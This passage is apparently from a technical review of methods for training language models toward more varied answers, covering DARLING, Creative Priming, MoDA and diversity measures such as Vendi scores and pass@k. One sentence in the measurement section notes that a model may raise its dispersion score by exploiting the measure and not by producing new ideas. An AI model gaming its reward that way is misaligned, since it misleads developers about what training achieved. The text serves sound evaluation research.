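The strategy reward can make a model less useful to someone who wants one answer. On a small arithmetic task, a small model with the reward solved 89.7% of problems within five attempts, compared with 79.3% without it. In one attempt, it solved only 39.0%, while the ordinary model still solved 79.3%. Some of the strategies were risky and made sense only as part of a set. The larger models lost no single-attempt accuracy on the maths problems, possibly because written solutions can use different methods and still reach the same result.

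### A second model that writes hints

Creative Priming trains a separate priming model instead of the answering model. The priming model reads the user's prompt and writes a primer, a few sentences of advice on how to approach it. The answering model then receives both, with instructions to prioritise the prompt over the primer and not to mention the advice. For the time-travel prompt from the previous section, one primer suggested looking for an object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the answering model described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

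Both models start as Qwen3-8B, but only the priming model learns. For each prompt it writes eight primers, and the answering model writes eight answers to each, which makes 64 answers in all. A primer's reward is the product of six scores between 0 and 1. Three of them concern the answers:

- their average quality multiplied by their deviation from the original model's stored answers;
- their distance from one another;
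- their distance from the answers that the other seven primers produced.

The other three scores rate the primer itself. One comes from a judge model, which rates whether the primer is specific, focused and faithful to the prompt, and whether it offers a way of thinking about the content. The last two measure the primer's distance from the other primers for the same prompt and from primers for different prompts, which discourages advice that would fit any prompt. GRPO then compares the eight primers and updates the priming model.

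With Creative Priming, someone who wants one ordinary answer can skip the primer and use the original model unchanged, which MoDA can't guarantee. Creative Priming still has the coordination limit, because the priming model writes its primers independently and two of them can lead to the same idea. It also can't add knowledge the answering model lacks.

### Does rewarding successful answers limit creativity?

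Albalak and colleagues designed the method around what they call the creative paradox. Rewarding a successful answer makes that answer more likely, but an idea is no longer new once the model has produced it. They conclude that training should reinforce the process that leads to creative answers, not the answers themselves.

The argument against training the answering model directly is strongest for fixed rewards, such as deviation. A dispersion reward falls as answers become more alike, so direct training doesn't have to end in repetition. Creative Priming also reinforces particular texts, since GRPO makes successful primers more likely. Six of the nine primers printed in the paper begin with "Focus on". The method also rewards distance between primers, which is a dispersion reward applied to primers instead of answers.

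The next table helps separate the effect of training from the effect of adding a second model and more text. Spread is again multiplied by 100. The last column counts distinct answers that were at least 0.2 away from every one of the original model's answers and at least as good as that model's average answer to the same prompt.

| Answers from Qwen3-8B | Spread | Distinct answers of 64 | Quality | Distinct, good and unusual |
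|---|---|---|---|---|
| No primer | 12.3 | 18.1 | 90.5 | – |
| Untrained primer | 20.6 | 20.0 | 91.7 | 4.5 |
| Primer trained without deviation | 31.2 | 39.5 | 88.2 | 16.1 |
| Primer trained with deviation | 33.4 | 45.3 | 85.7 | 22.8 |

An untrained primer also requires a second model and extra text. It increased spread 44% as much as the primer trained without deviation, but added only 1.9 distinct answers, well within the margin of error. The new ideas therefore came mainly from training the primer.

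The gap might also come from extra training samples, since Creative Priming produces 64 answers per prompt and DGRPO only eight. But in the group-size experiment described earlier, DGRPO did worse on most measures with 64 answers than with eight, so the number of samples alone doesn't explain the gap. That experiment doesn't establish the paradox either, because the fixed deviation reward may have caused the worse results. Creative Priming also used a 70-billion-parameter judge with detailed criteria for a good primer, which DGRPO lacked. The earlier comparison with a fault-finding judge showed that those criteria contribute a lot.

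Albalak and colleagues also had models trained directly on answers, with DGRPO or DARLING, write primers for the original Qwen3-8B. They scored the resulting answers with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers, and counted only good and unusual ones. The score was 1.48 with primers from an untrained priming model, 2.79 with DGRPO's, 3.22 with DARLING's and 4.70 with those of the trained priming model. Of the results, this one fits the argument least well, because if direct training had taught these models only to repeat successful answers, they should not have become better at writing primers.

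Albalak and colleagues take this result as support for priming, and it offers some. The DARLING model scored only 2.60 when it answered the prompts itself, so its training was more useful for writing hints than answers. A cleaner test would train the answering and priming models with the same judge, rewards and number of samples. For now, the evidence that trained primers work is much stronger than the evidence for the paradox.

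### Transfer to commercial models

A primer is ordinary text, so researchers can give it to a model whose weights they can't access. Albalak and colleagues took the priming model they had trained with Qwen3-8B and paired it with four commercial models. They compared this with verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks for several answers in one response, each with an estimated probability, and tells the model to favor unlikely ones. The table shows the number of distinct answers out of 64, with quality in brackets.

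| Answering model | Prompt alone | Trained primer | Verbalized sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 (90.2) | 28.5 (94.3) | 23.9 (90.6) | 44.5 (92.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 (91.7) | 18.4 (95.1) | 24.5 (92.2) | 43.5 (94.6) |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.0 (90.6) | 26.8 (91.1) | 29.4 (83.2) | 45.7 (83.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 (89.7) | 32.3 (94.3) | 24.8 (85.2) | 45.5 (90.0) |

The primer multiplied the number of distinct answers by 4.5 to 10, and quality rose slightly for every model. This is a large effect for a primer that had never been paired with any of them. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the primer's training, because the experiment didn't include an untrained primer. The commercial models repeated themselves far more than Qwen3-8B did, so almost any change to the prompt might have helped them more than it would have helped Qwen3-8B.

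Verbalized sampling needs no training and produced a similar number of distinct answers, although quality fell for both GPT models. It also coordinates the answers to some extent, because the model writes all eight in one response and can make each differ from those before it. Combining it with primers may have worked so well because primers widen the range of ideas and writing the answers together reduces repeats.

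### When the added cost is worthwhile

Asking for several short answers in a single response is worth trying before training anything. It works less well for long answers, which share the model's output limit, and for models whose answers get worse when they write lists.

Numbered roles add almost no computation when generating an answer, but they require access to the weights and a full training run. They make most sense when one person will see several answers side by side and there are about as many answers as roles. With twelve answers from six roles, each role answers twice and repeats become likely again. If a thousand people each see one answer, assigning them roles at random is the same as independent sampling, so an ordinary dispersion reward would be enough. Given how well the single-role model performed, a builder should train one as a baseline before adding more roles.

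A separate priming model takes more compute to run, because it writes a primer before every answer. Training it required eight times as many answers per prompt as DGRPO did at its usual group size, plus the judge's ratings. The extra compute is easiest to justify when the answering model is available only through a commercial interface, when its ordinary behavior must not change, or when one priming model can serve several answering models.

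## Measuring the outcome, and what comparisons have found

A model may raise its dispersion score during training by exploiting the measure rather than by producing more ideas. To check, a developer has to sample answers to prompts not used in training and compare the trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. The developer also needs to compare them with answers from a model trained in the same way on quality alone, to tell whether the dispersion reward prevented a loss of variety that ordinary training would have caused.

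### How many answers, and at what temperature

A test should sample at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, so that it measures the model's own probabilities, which training changed. Albalak and colleagues tested their models this way, sampling 64 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers removed the reasoning before scoring.

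Raising the temperature is also the easiest way to get more variety, so it makes a good baseline. If an untrained model does as well at a higher temperature, the training wasn't worth doing. Li and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 and plotted quality against the number of distinct answers. DARLING's curve lay above those of GRPO and the untrained model at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

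The number of answers sampled can change which model measures as more diverse. Suppose model A has five equally likely ideas, while model B gives one idea 70% of the time and 30 others 1% of the time each.

| | Ideas in 10 answers | Ideas in 64 answers | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.5 | 5.0 | 80% |
| Model B | 3.9 | 15.2 | 51% |

Model A is better for someone who will read a handful of gift suggestions, and B is better for a research team that can review dozens of hypotheses. A developer who samples 64 answers can estimate the count for ten by drawing random subsets, so it makes sense to take the larger sample and report both counts.

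### Four measures

To compare the measures, suppose ten answers to the wallet question name Amazon seven times, Fossil twice and Bellroy once.

NoveltyBench's measure is the number of distinct clusters, which is three here. It would still be three if the clusters held eight, one and one answers, so it doesn't show what share of the answers fall in the largest cluster.

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance over all pairs of answers. If two answers are at distance 0 when they name the same store and distance 1 otherwise, then 23 of the 45 pairs differ and the score is 0.51. Unlike the cluster count, this score doesn't rise just because the sample is larger, but a model can reach a high value with only two ideas.

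The Vendi score, or effective number of different answers, starts from a matrix $K$ of similarities (one minus the distance), divides it by the number of answers $n$, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. In the example, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is 2.2. This is lower than the number of clusters, which is three, because most of the answers are Amazon.

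With real embeddings the score is much lower, because answers to one prompt share a topic. Ten entirely different ideas that are all 0.3 apart score only 3.2. This probably explains much of why the untrained Qwen3-8B had a Vendi score of 2.12 in Albalak and colleagues' test, although the classifier found 18.1 clusters in the same 64 answers. Vendi scores from different embedding networks aren't comparable.

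Problems with checkable answers allow the fourth measure, pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ sampled attempts at a problem are correct, an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. Li and colleagues sampled 256 attempts per problem to estimate pass@128.

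A high pass@k can come from accuracy as well as variety, so it needs to be read alongside pass@1. It is also a poor measure for multiple-choice questions, because guessing at random among four options gives a pass@5 of 76%. Five of the seven general ability tests in *Forty Shades of Blue* offer a fixed choice of answers. Across all seven, one version of DARLING scored below the untrained model with one attempt (57.9% against 62.9%) but above it with five (84.4% against 81.8%). More varied guessing could produce that pattern without any new reasoning.

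### A separate embedding and a quality filter

A test should measure the distance between answers with a different embedding network from the one used in training, since the model may have adapted to that network's quirks. Albalak and colleagues trained with a network from the Qwen3 family and tested with one from another developer, Jina.

Low-quality answers can also inflate the cluster count. Suppose half of a model's answers repeat one good idea and the other half are all different but useless. Average quality is middling and the number of clusters is high, but a reader gets only one usable idea. Reporting average quality next to the cluster count doesn't reveal this, because neither figure shows whether the same answers are both good and different. Discarding answers below a quality threshold before counting clusters fixes the problem.

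Mean distance is a poor measure after filtering because a model with only two surviving answers 0.5 apart would score higher than a model with thirty that are 0.4 apart on average. Albalak and colleagues use cluster counts and Vendi scores for this reason.

The quality threshold is the untrained model's average score on the same prompt. This is strict, since about half of that model's own answers would fail if their scores were symmetric around the average. For a product, a fixed minimum that people consider acceptable may be more useful. Surprise is also one of the judge's six general criteria, so an answer can gain quality points for being unusual.

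The second condition requires a distance of at least 0.2 from the untrained model's answers, which tests whether ideas are new to the model. Such novelty matters for creativity research but less for someone who wants five different gift suggestions. Many of the results below depend on this condition.

### The comparisons

The table combines three sets of tests. Cluster counts can't be compared across rows because the starting models and the number of answers differ. DivPO, one of the alternative methods, is a version of direct preference optimization in which the preferred response is the most unusual of the good ones and the rejected response is the most typical of the poor ones.

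| Test and starting model | Measure | Untrained | Quality only | DARLING | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING's own, Llama-3.1-8B | Clusters in 10 answers | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 | DivPO 4.34 |
| DARLING's own, Llama-3.3-70B | Clusters in 10 answers | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 | – |
| DARLING's own, Qwen3-4B-Base | pass@128 in maths | 50.2% | 53.4% | 61.0% | – |
| DARLING's own, Qwen3-14B-Base | pass@128 in maths | 55.3% | 60.0% | 70.2% | – |
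| Creative Priming study, Qwen3-8B | Clusters in 64 answers | 18.1 | – | 20.5 | DGRPO 37.1, Creative Priming 39.5 |
| Creative Priming study, Qwen3-8B | Clusters after both filters | – | – | 1.8 | DGRPO 6.0, Creative Priming 16.1 |
| MoDA study, Qwen3-8B | Mean distance on NoveltyBench | 0.22 | – | 0.28 or 0.34 | DivPO 0.38, MoDA 0.47 |

None of these studies includes DQO, SetPO or Poly-EPO, whose own tests appear in the section on set-level objectives.

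#### DARLING's own tests

DARLING gave better answers as well as more varied ones. At 70 billion parameters, its win rate on AlpacaEval was 80.4%, compared with 73.3% for quality-only training and 44.6% for the untrained model. On EQ-Bench, a creative writing test that ranks models by pairwise comparisons, DARLING raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rating from 636 to 905, while quality-only training raised it to 659. DARLING showed no clear advantage on difficult prompts, many of them maths and coding, where the 8-billion-parameter DARLING model won 31.1% of comparisons and the quality-only model won 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

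The maths results are the strongest evidence for the method because they don't depend on a diversity classifier. At 14 billion parameters, average single-attempt accuracy across four competitions was 36.1% with DARLING and 32.2% with quality-only training. (The paper's summary gives a gain of 1.9 points, but its full results work out to 3.9.) The gain was larger with 128 attempts (pass@128), as expected if the model tries more approaches. It was largest on HMMT, the hardest competition, where pass@128 rose from 34.4% to 50.4%. HMMT and two of the other competitions have only 30 problems each, so the HMMT gain is about five problems.

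#### The Creative Priming study

Filtering left only 6.0 of DGRPO's 37.1 clusters, but the distance condition removed more of them than the quality condition did, so the drop doesn't show that most of its new ideas were bad. Albalak and colleagues also report the area under the curve of surviving clusters against the quality threshold, from 0 to 100. Dividing that area by a model's average quality gives a rough estimate of how many clusters pass the distance condition alone.

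| Training | All clusters | Far enough from the untrained model (estimate) | Also good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGRPO | 37.1 | 12 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | 20.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Creative Priming | 39.5 | 24 | 16.1 |
| DGRPO with deviation | 33.4 | 23 | 7.6 |
| DARLING with deviation | 28.1 | 23 | 16.4 |
| Creative Priming with deviation | 45.3 | 34 | 22.8 |

Without the deviation reward, DGRPO had no incentive to move away from the untrained model's answers, and about two thirds of its clusters failed the distance condition. About six more failed on quality. With the deviation reward, poor quality was the main reason clusters failed, ruling out about two thirds of those that had passed the distance condition.

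DARLING had the highest average quality of any method but no more spread than the untrained model. Its low filtered count again mostly reflects the distance condition. With a deviation reward added to both methods, DARLING kept more than twice as many clusters as DGRPO. But the ranking is uncertain because DGRPO had a slightly higher Vendi score among the surviving answers (2.85 vs. 2.60).

Creative Priming led on the filtered counts with and without the deviation reward. It still led when Albalak and colleagues varied both thresholds over their full range, so its advantage doesn't depend on the cutoffs they chose. Its training also used a judge and many more answers per prompt (see the previous section).

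They tried to recover DGRPO's lost quality by raising the quality factor in its reward to a higher power, up to 2. Quality stayed between 76.5 and 80.1, and they concluded that reweighting has little effect on the trade-off. The result may be due to their choice of quality factor, a logistic function of the reward-model score. It is already 0.993 at a score of 0, and its square is 0.986, so the higher power barely changes the reward for most answers. Centering the logistic function on a higher score would be a better test.

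#### The MoDA study

*Forty Shades of Blue* trained two versions of DARLING on Qwen3-8B, one with MoDA's training prompts and one with WildChat prompts, as in the original recipe. It tested them on four kinds of open-ended task. In HypoBench, the model proposes a hypothesis that explains a dataset, and in PreScience, it writes the title and abstract of a future paper that builds on a list of earlier ones. The table shows mean distance, with answer quality in brackets, for models that answer without reasoning first.

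| Task | Untrained | DARLING, MoDA's prompts | DARLING, WildChat | DivPO | MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.22 (4.58) | 0.28 (5.24) | 0.34 (4.00) | 0.38 (4.87) | 0.47 (5.47) |
| Infinite-Chat | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| HypoBench | 0.14 (4.03) | 0.22 (3.44) | 0.21 (3.73) | 0.20 (3.89) | 0.55 (3.80) |
| PreScience | 0.16 (4.25) | 0.54 (2.33) | 0.19 (4.03) | 0.23 (3.96) | 0.18 (3.96) |
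| General ability | 62.9% | 57.9% | 62.7% | 66.2% | 73.2% |

MoDA had the most variety on three of the four tasks and the highest general accuracy. Its clearest win was on NoveltyBench, where it also had the best answers. On HypoBench, the distance between its answers nearly quadrupled, but quality fell by 0.23.

MoDA barely increased variety on PreScience. One version of DARLING had three times MoDA's distance, but its quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33, so much of that distance may come from poor answers. Untrained Llama and GLM models also had large distances and low quality on this task. DivPO is the more useful comparison because it matched MoDA's quality and had somewhat more variety.

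The study doesn't score the quality of Infinite-Chat answers. Its plot of quality against diversity uses general accuracy for quality and the distance between Infinite-Chat answers for diversity, so a model could do well on both axes and still give poor answers to the Infinite-Chat prompts. This is a particular concern for the version of MoDA that reasons before answering, because its Infinite-Chat answers were 0.91 apart, which is very far for answers to the same question, and its quality on NoveltyBench fell.

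MoDA's lead is much smaller on the paper's second diversity measure, a classifier that predicts whether two answers are conceptually different. MoDA averaged 0.482 over the four tasks, and the first version of DARLING averaged 0.477. Much of DARLING's average comes from its PreScience answers, which were varied but poor. This is another reason to filter out poor answers before measuring diversity.

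### Why the results for DARLING disagree

DARLING looks strong in its own tests and weak in the other two studies, but the studies use different baselines. In its own test on the 8-billion-parameter model, DARLING gave only 4% more distinct answers than the untrained model. Its advantage over quality-only training was much larger, because that training removed more than half of the variety. In the Creative Priming study, DARLING gave 13% more clusters than the untrained model, which was within the margin of error, and the study had no quality-only model for comparison. Both results are consistent with DARLING mostly preserving the variety a model already has.

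The starting model also matters. Llama-3.3-70B was much more repetitive than the 8-billion-parameter model, and DARLING raised its count to 44% above the untrained model's. Qwen3 models may also lose less variety in quality-only training than Llama models do. GX-Chen and colleagues found almost no loss on Qwen3-1.7B, and MoDA's ablation found only a small one on Qwen3-8B. If so, DARLING had less loss to prevent on Qwen3-8B.

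The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Cluster counts should favor DARLING in both studies that use them, because the test classifier and DARLING's reward rely on the same human labels. Mean distance probably works against DARLING's long answers. The number of answers sampled also differs. NoveltyBench normally uses ten, and a count over 64 gives far more weight to rare ideas.

Implementation details could matter just as much. Albalak and colleagues say that all their models used GRPO with division by the standard deviation and differed only in the reward. Li and colleagues had dropped that division from DARLING, and in their ablation, including it reduced the number of distinct answers by more than a third. If Albalak and colleagues applied the division to DARLING, they tested a weaker version of the method.

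The two studies also used different reward models, which matters because DARLING multiplies quality by diversity and so favors repetition when quality scores are negative. Albalak and colleagues centered DGRPO's quality function at −5, which suggests that their reward model gives negative scores fairly often.

Albalak and colleagues trained DARLING for ten epochs (passes through the training prompts), as in the original recipe, and tested it after every second epoch. It gave 26.5 clusters at a quality of 94.0 after four epochs, and 20.5 at 93.6 after ten. The error margins overlap, but a developer who compared saved versions on a separate set of prompts might well have picked the earlier one. No version came close to Creative Priming on the filtered counts.

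In the MoDA study, the results depended on the training prompts. On NoveltyBench, the version trained on MoDA's prompts improved in both variety and quality. The version trained on WildChat had even more variety, but its quality was lower than the untrained model's. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that the tests of variety used the numbered roles for every method, including DARLING, which was trained without them.

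A fair rerun would train DARLING and a quality-only model from the same starting point, without the division, and report clusters for both 10 and 64 answers. Without that rerun, the published figures don't show that DARLING is a weaker method than DGRPO.

### Larger groups in training

As described earlier, Albalak and colleagues trained DGRPO with deviation using group sizes from 8 to 64. Their results look less discouraging when we count only answers that are both good and unusual.

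| Group size | Mean distance | Deviation | Clusters | Quality | Clusters after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.340 | 0.256 | 33.4 | 77.3 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 0.338 | 0.269 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 0.316 | 0.280 | 35.8 | 81.5 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 0.286 | 0.335 | 24.5 | 69.1 | 9.7 |

Going from 8 to 32 responses doubled the number of clusters that were both good and unusual, but going from 32 to 64 reversed much of that gain. Even the best of these runs had fewer such clusters than Creative Priming with deviation, which had 22.8.

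Quality fell, rose and fell again as the groups grew, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the pattern. The study's error margins describe variation between prompts and don't show how much a second training run with the same settings would differ. Only deviation and mean distance changed steadily, which fits the earlier explanation that larger groups help the model follow the fixed deviation reward.

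### When the prompt states how often each answer should occur

More variety isn't always better, even when several answers are valid. A researcher who simulates a survey may ask a model to answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. The right test then is how closely the samples match those shares. A standard measure is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities $p$ and the target $q$:

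$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac12\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

If the model says "yes" 75% of the time, the distance is 0.05. Chance alone produces some distance in a finite sample. Ten flips of a fair coin, for example, are on average 0.12 away from an even split, so the test should subtract the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws.

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for this task. The model could usually state a distribution's parameters correctly but not sample from it. It gave heads a probability of 67.8% when asked to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time.

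Their reward for a response with outcome $x_i$ is

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

where $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other responses in the group with the same outcome. An outcome that is too rare earns a positive reward, and one that is too common earns a negative one.

This is closely related to DARLING's dispersion score. When each outcome is its own cluster, the share of peers that differ from response $i$ is $D_i = 1 - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)$, so

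$$A_i = 2\left(D_i + q(x_i) - 1\right)$$

If all outcomes should be equally common, $q(x_i)$ cancels out of the advantage, as the constant in GAPO's reward does, leaving an ordinary dispersion reward. Used alone, a cluster-based dispersion reward therefore trains the model towards an even split, whatever split the prompt specifies. In the survey example, it would move a model from 75/25 to 50/50 and increase the error from 0.05 to 0.20. For the coin, an even split would be closer to the target than 67.8% heads, but still far from it. Including $q(x_i)$ corrects the reward in both cases.

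Training with the full reward lowered the probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%. On 100 targets from families of distributions not seen in training, it lowered the median error after subtracting chance from 0.59 to 0.38. Verbalized sampling, the prompting method that worked well for open-ended answers, lowered it only to 0.52. Scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed. In a separate experiment with survey answers and draws from an urn, training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2.1 points.

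Arabi and colleagues also tried giving every response in a set of 64 the same score, based on how well the set matched the target. After training, the median error on most of the training targets was the same as before. A reward that gave only the sign of $A_i$ worked about as well as the full reward for most distributions, but failed when many outcomes should be rare. In a group of 64, an outcome with a target of 0.1% is either absent or already too common, so the sign is the same as it would be for a target of 1%.

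A developer can check for this side effect by testing the model on prompts that state the probability of each answer. If a model trained for dispersion moves towards giving each answer equally often on these prompts, the developer should either exclude such prompts from the dispersion reward or give them a reward that includes the stated probabilities.
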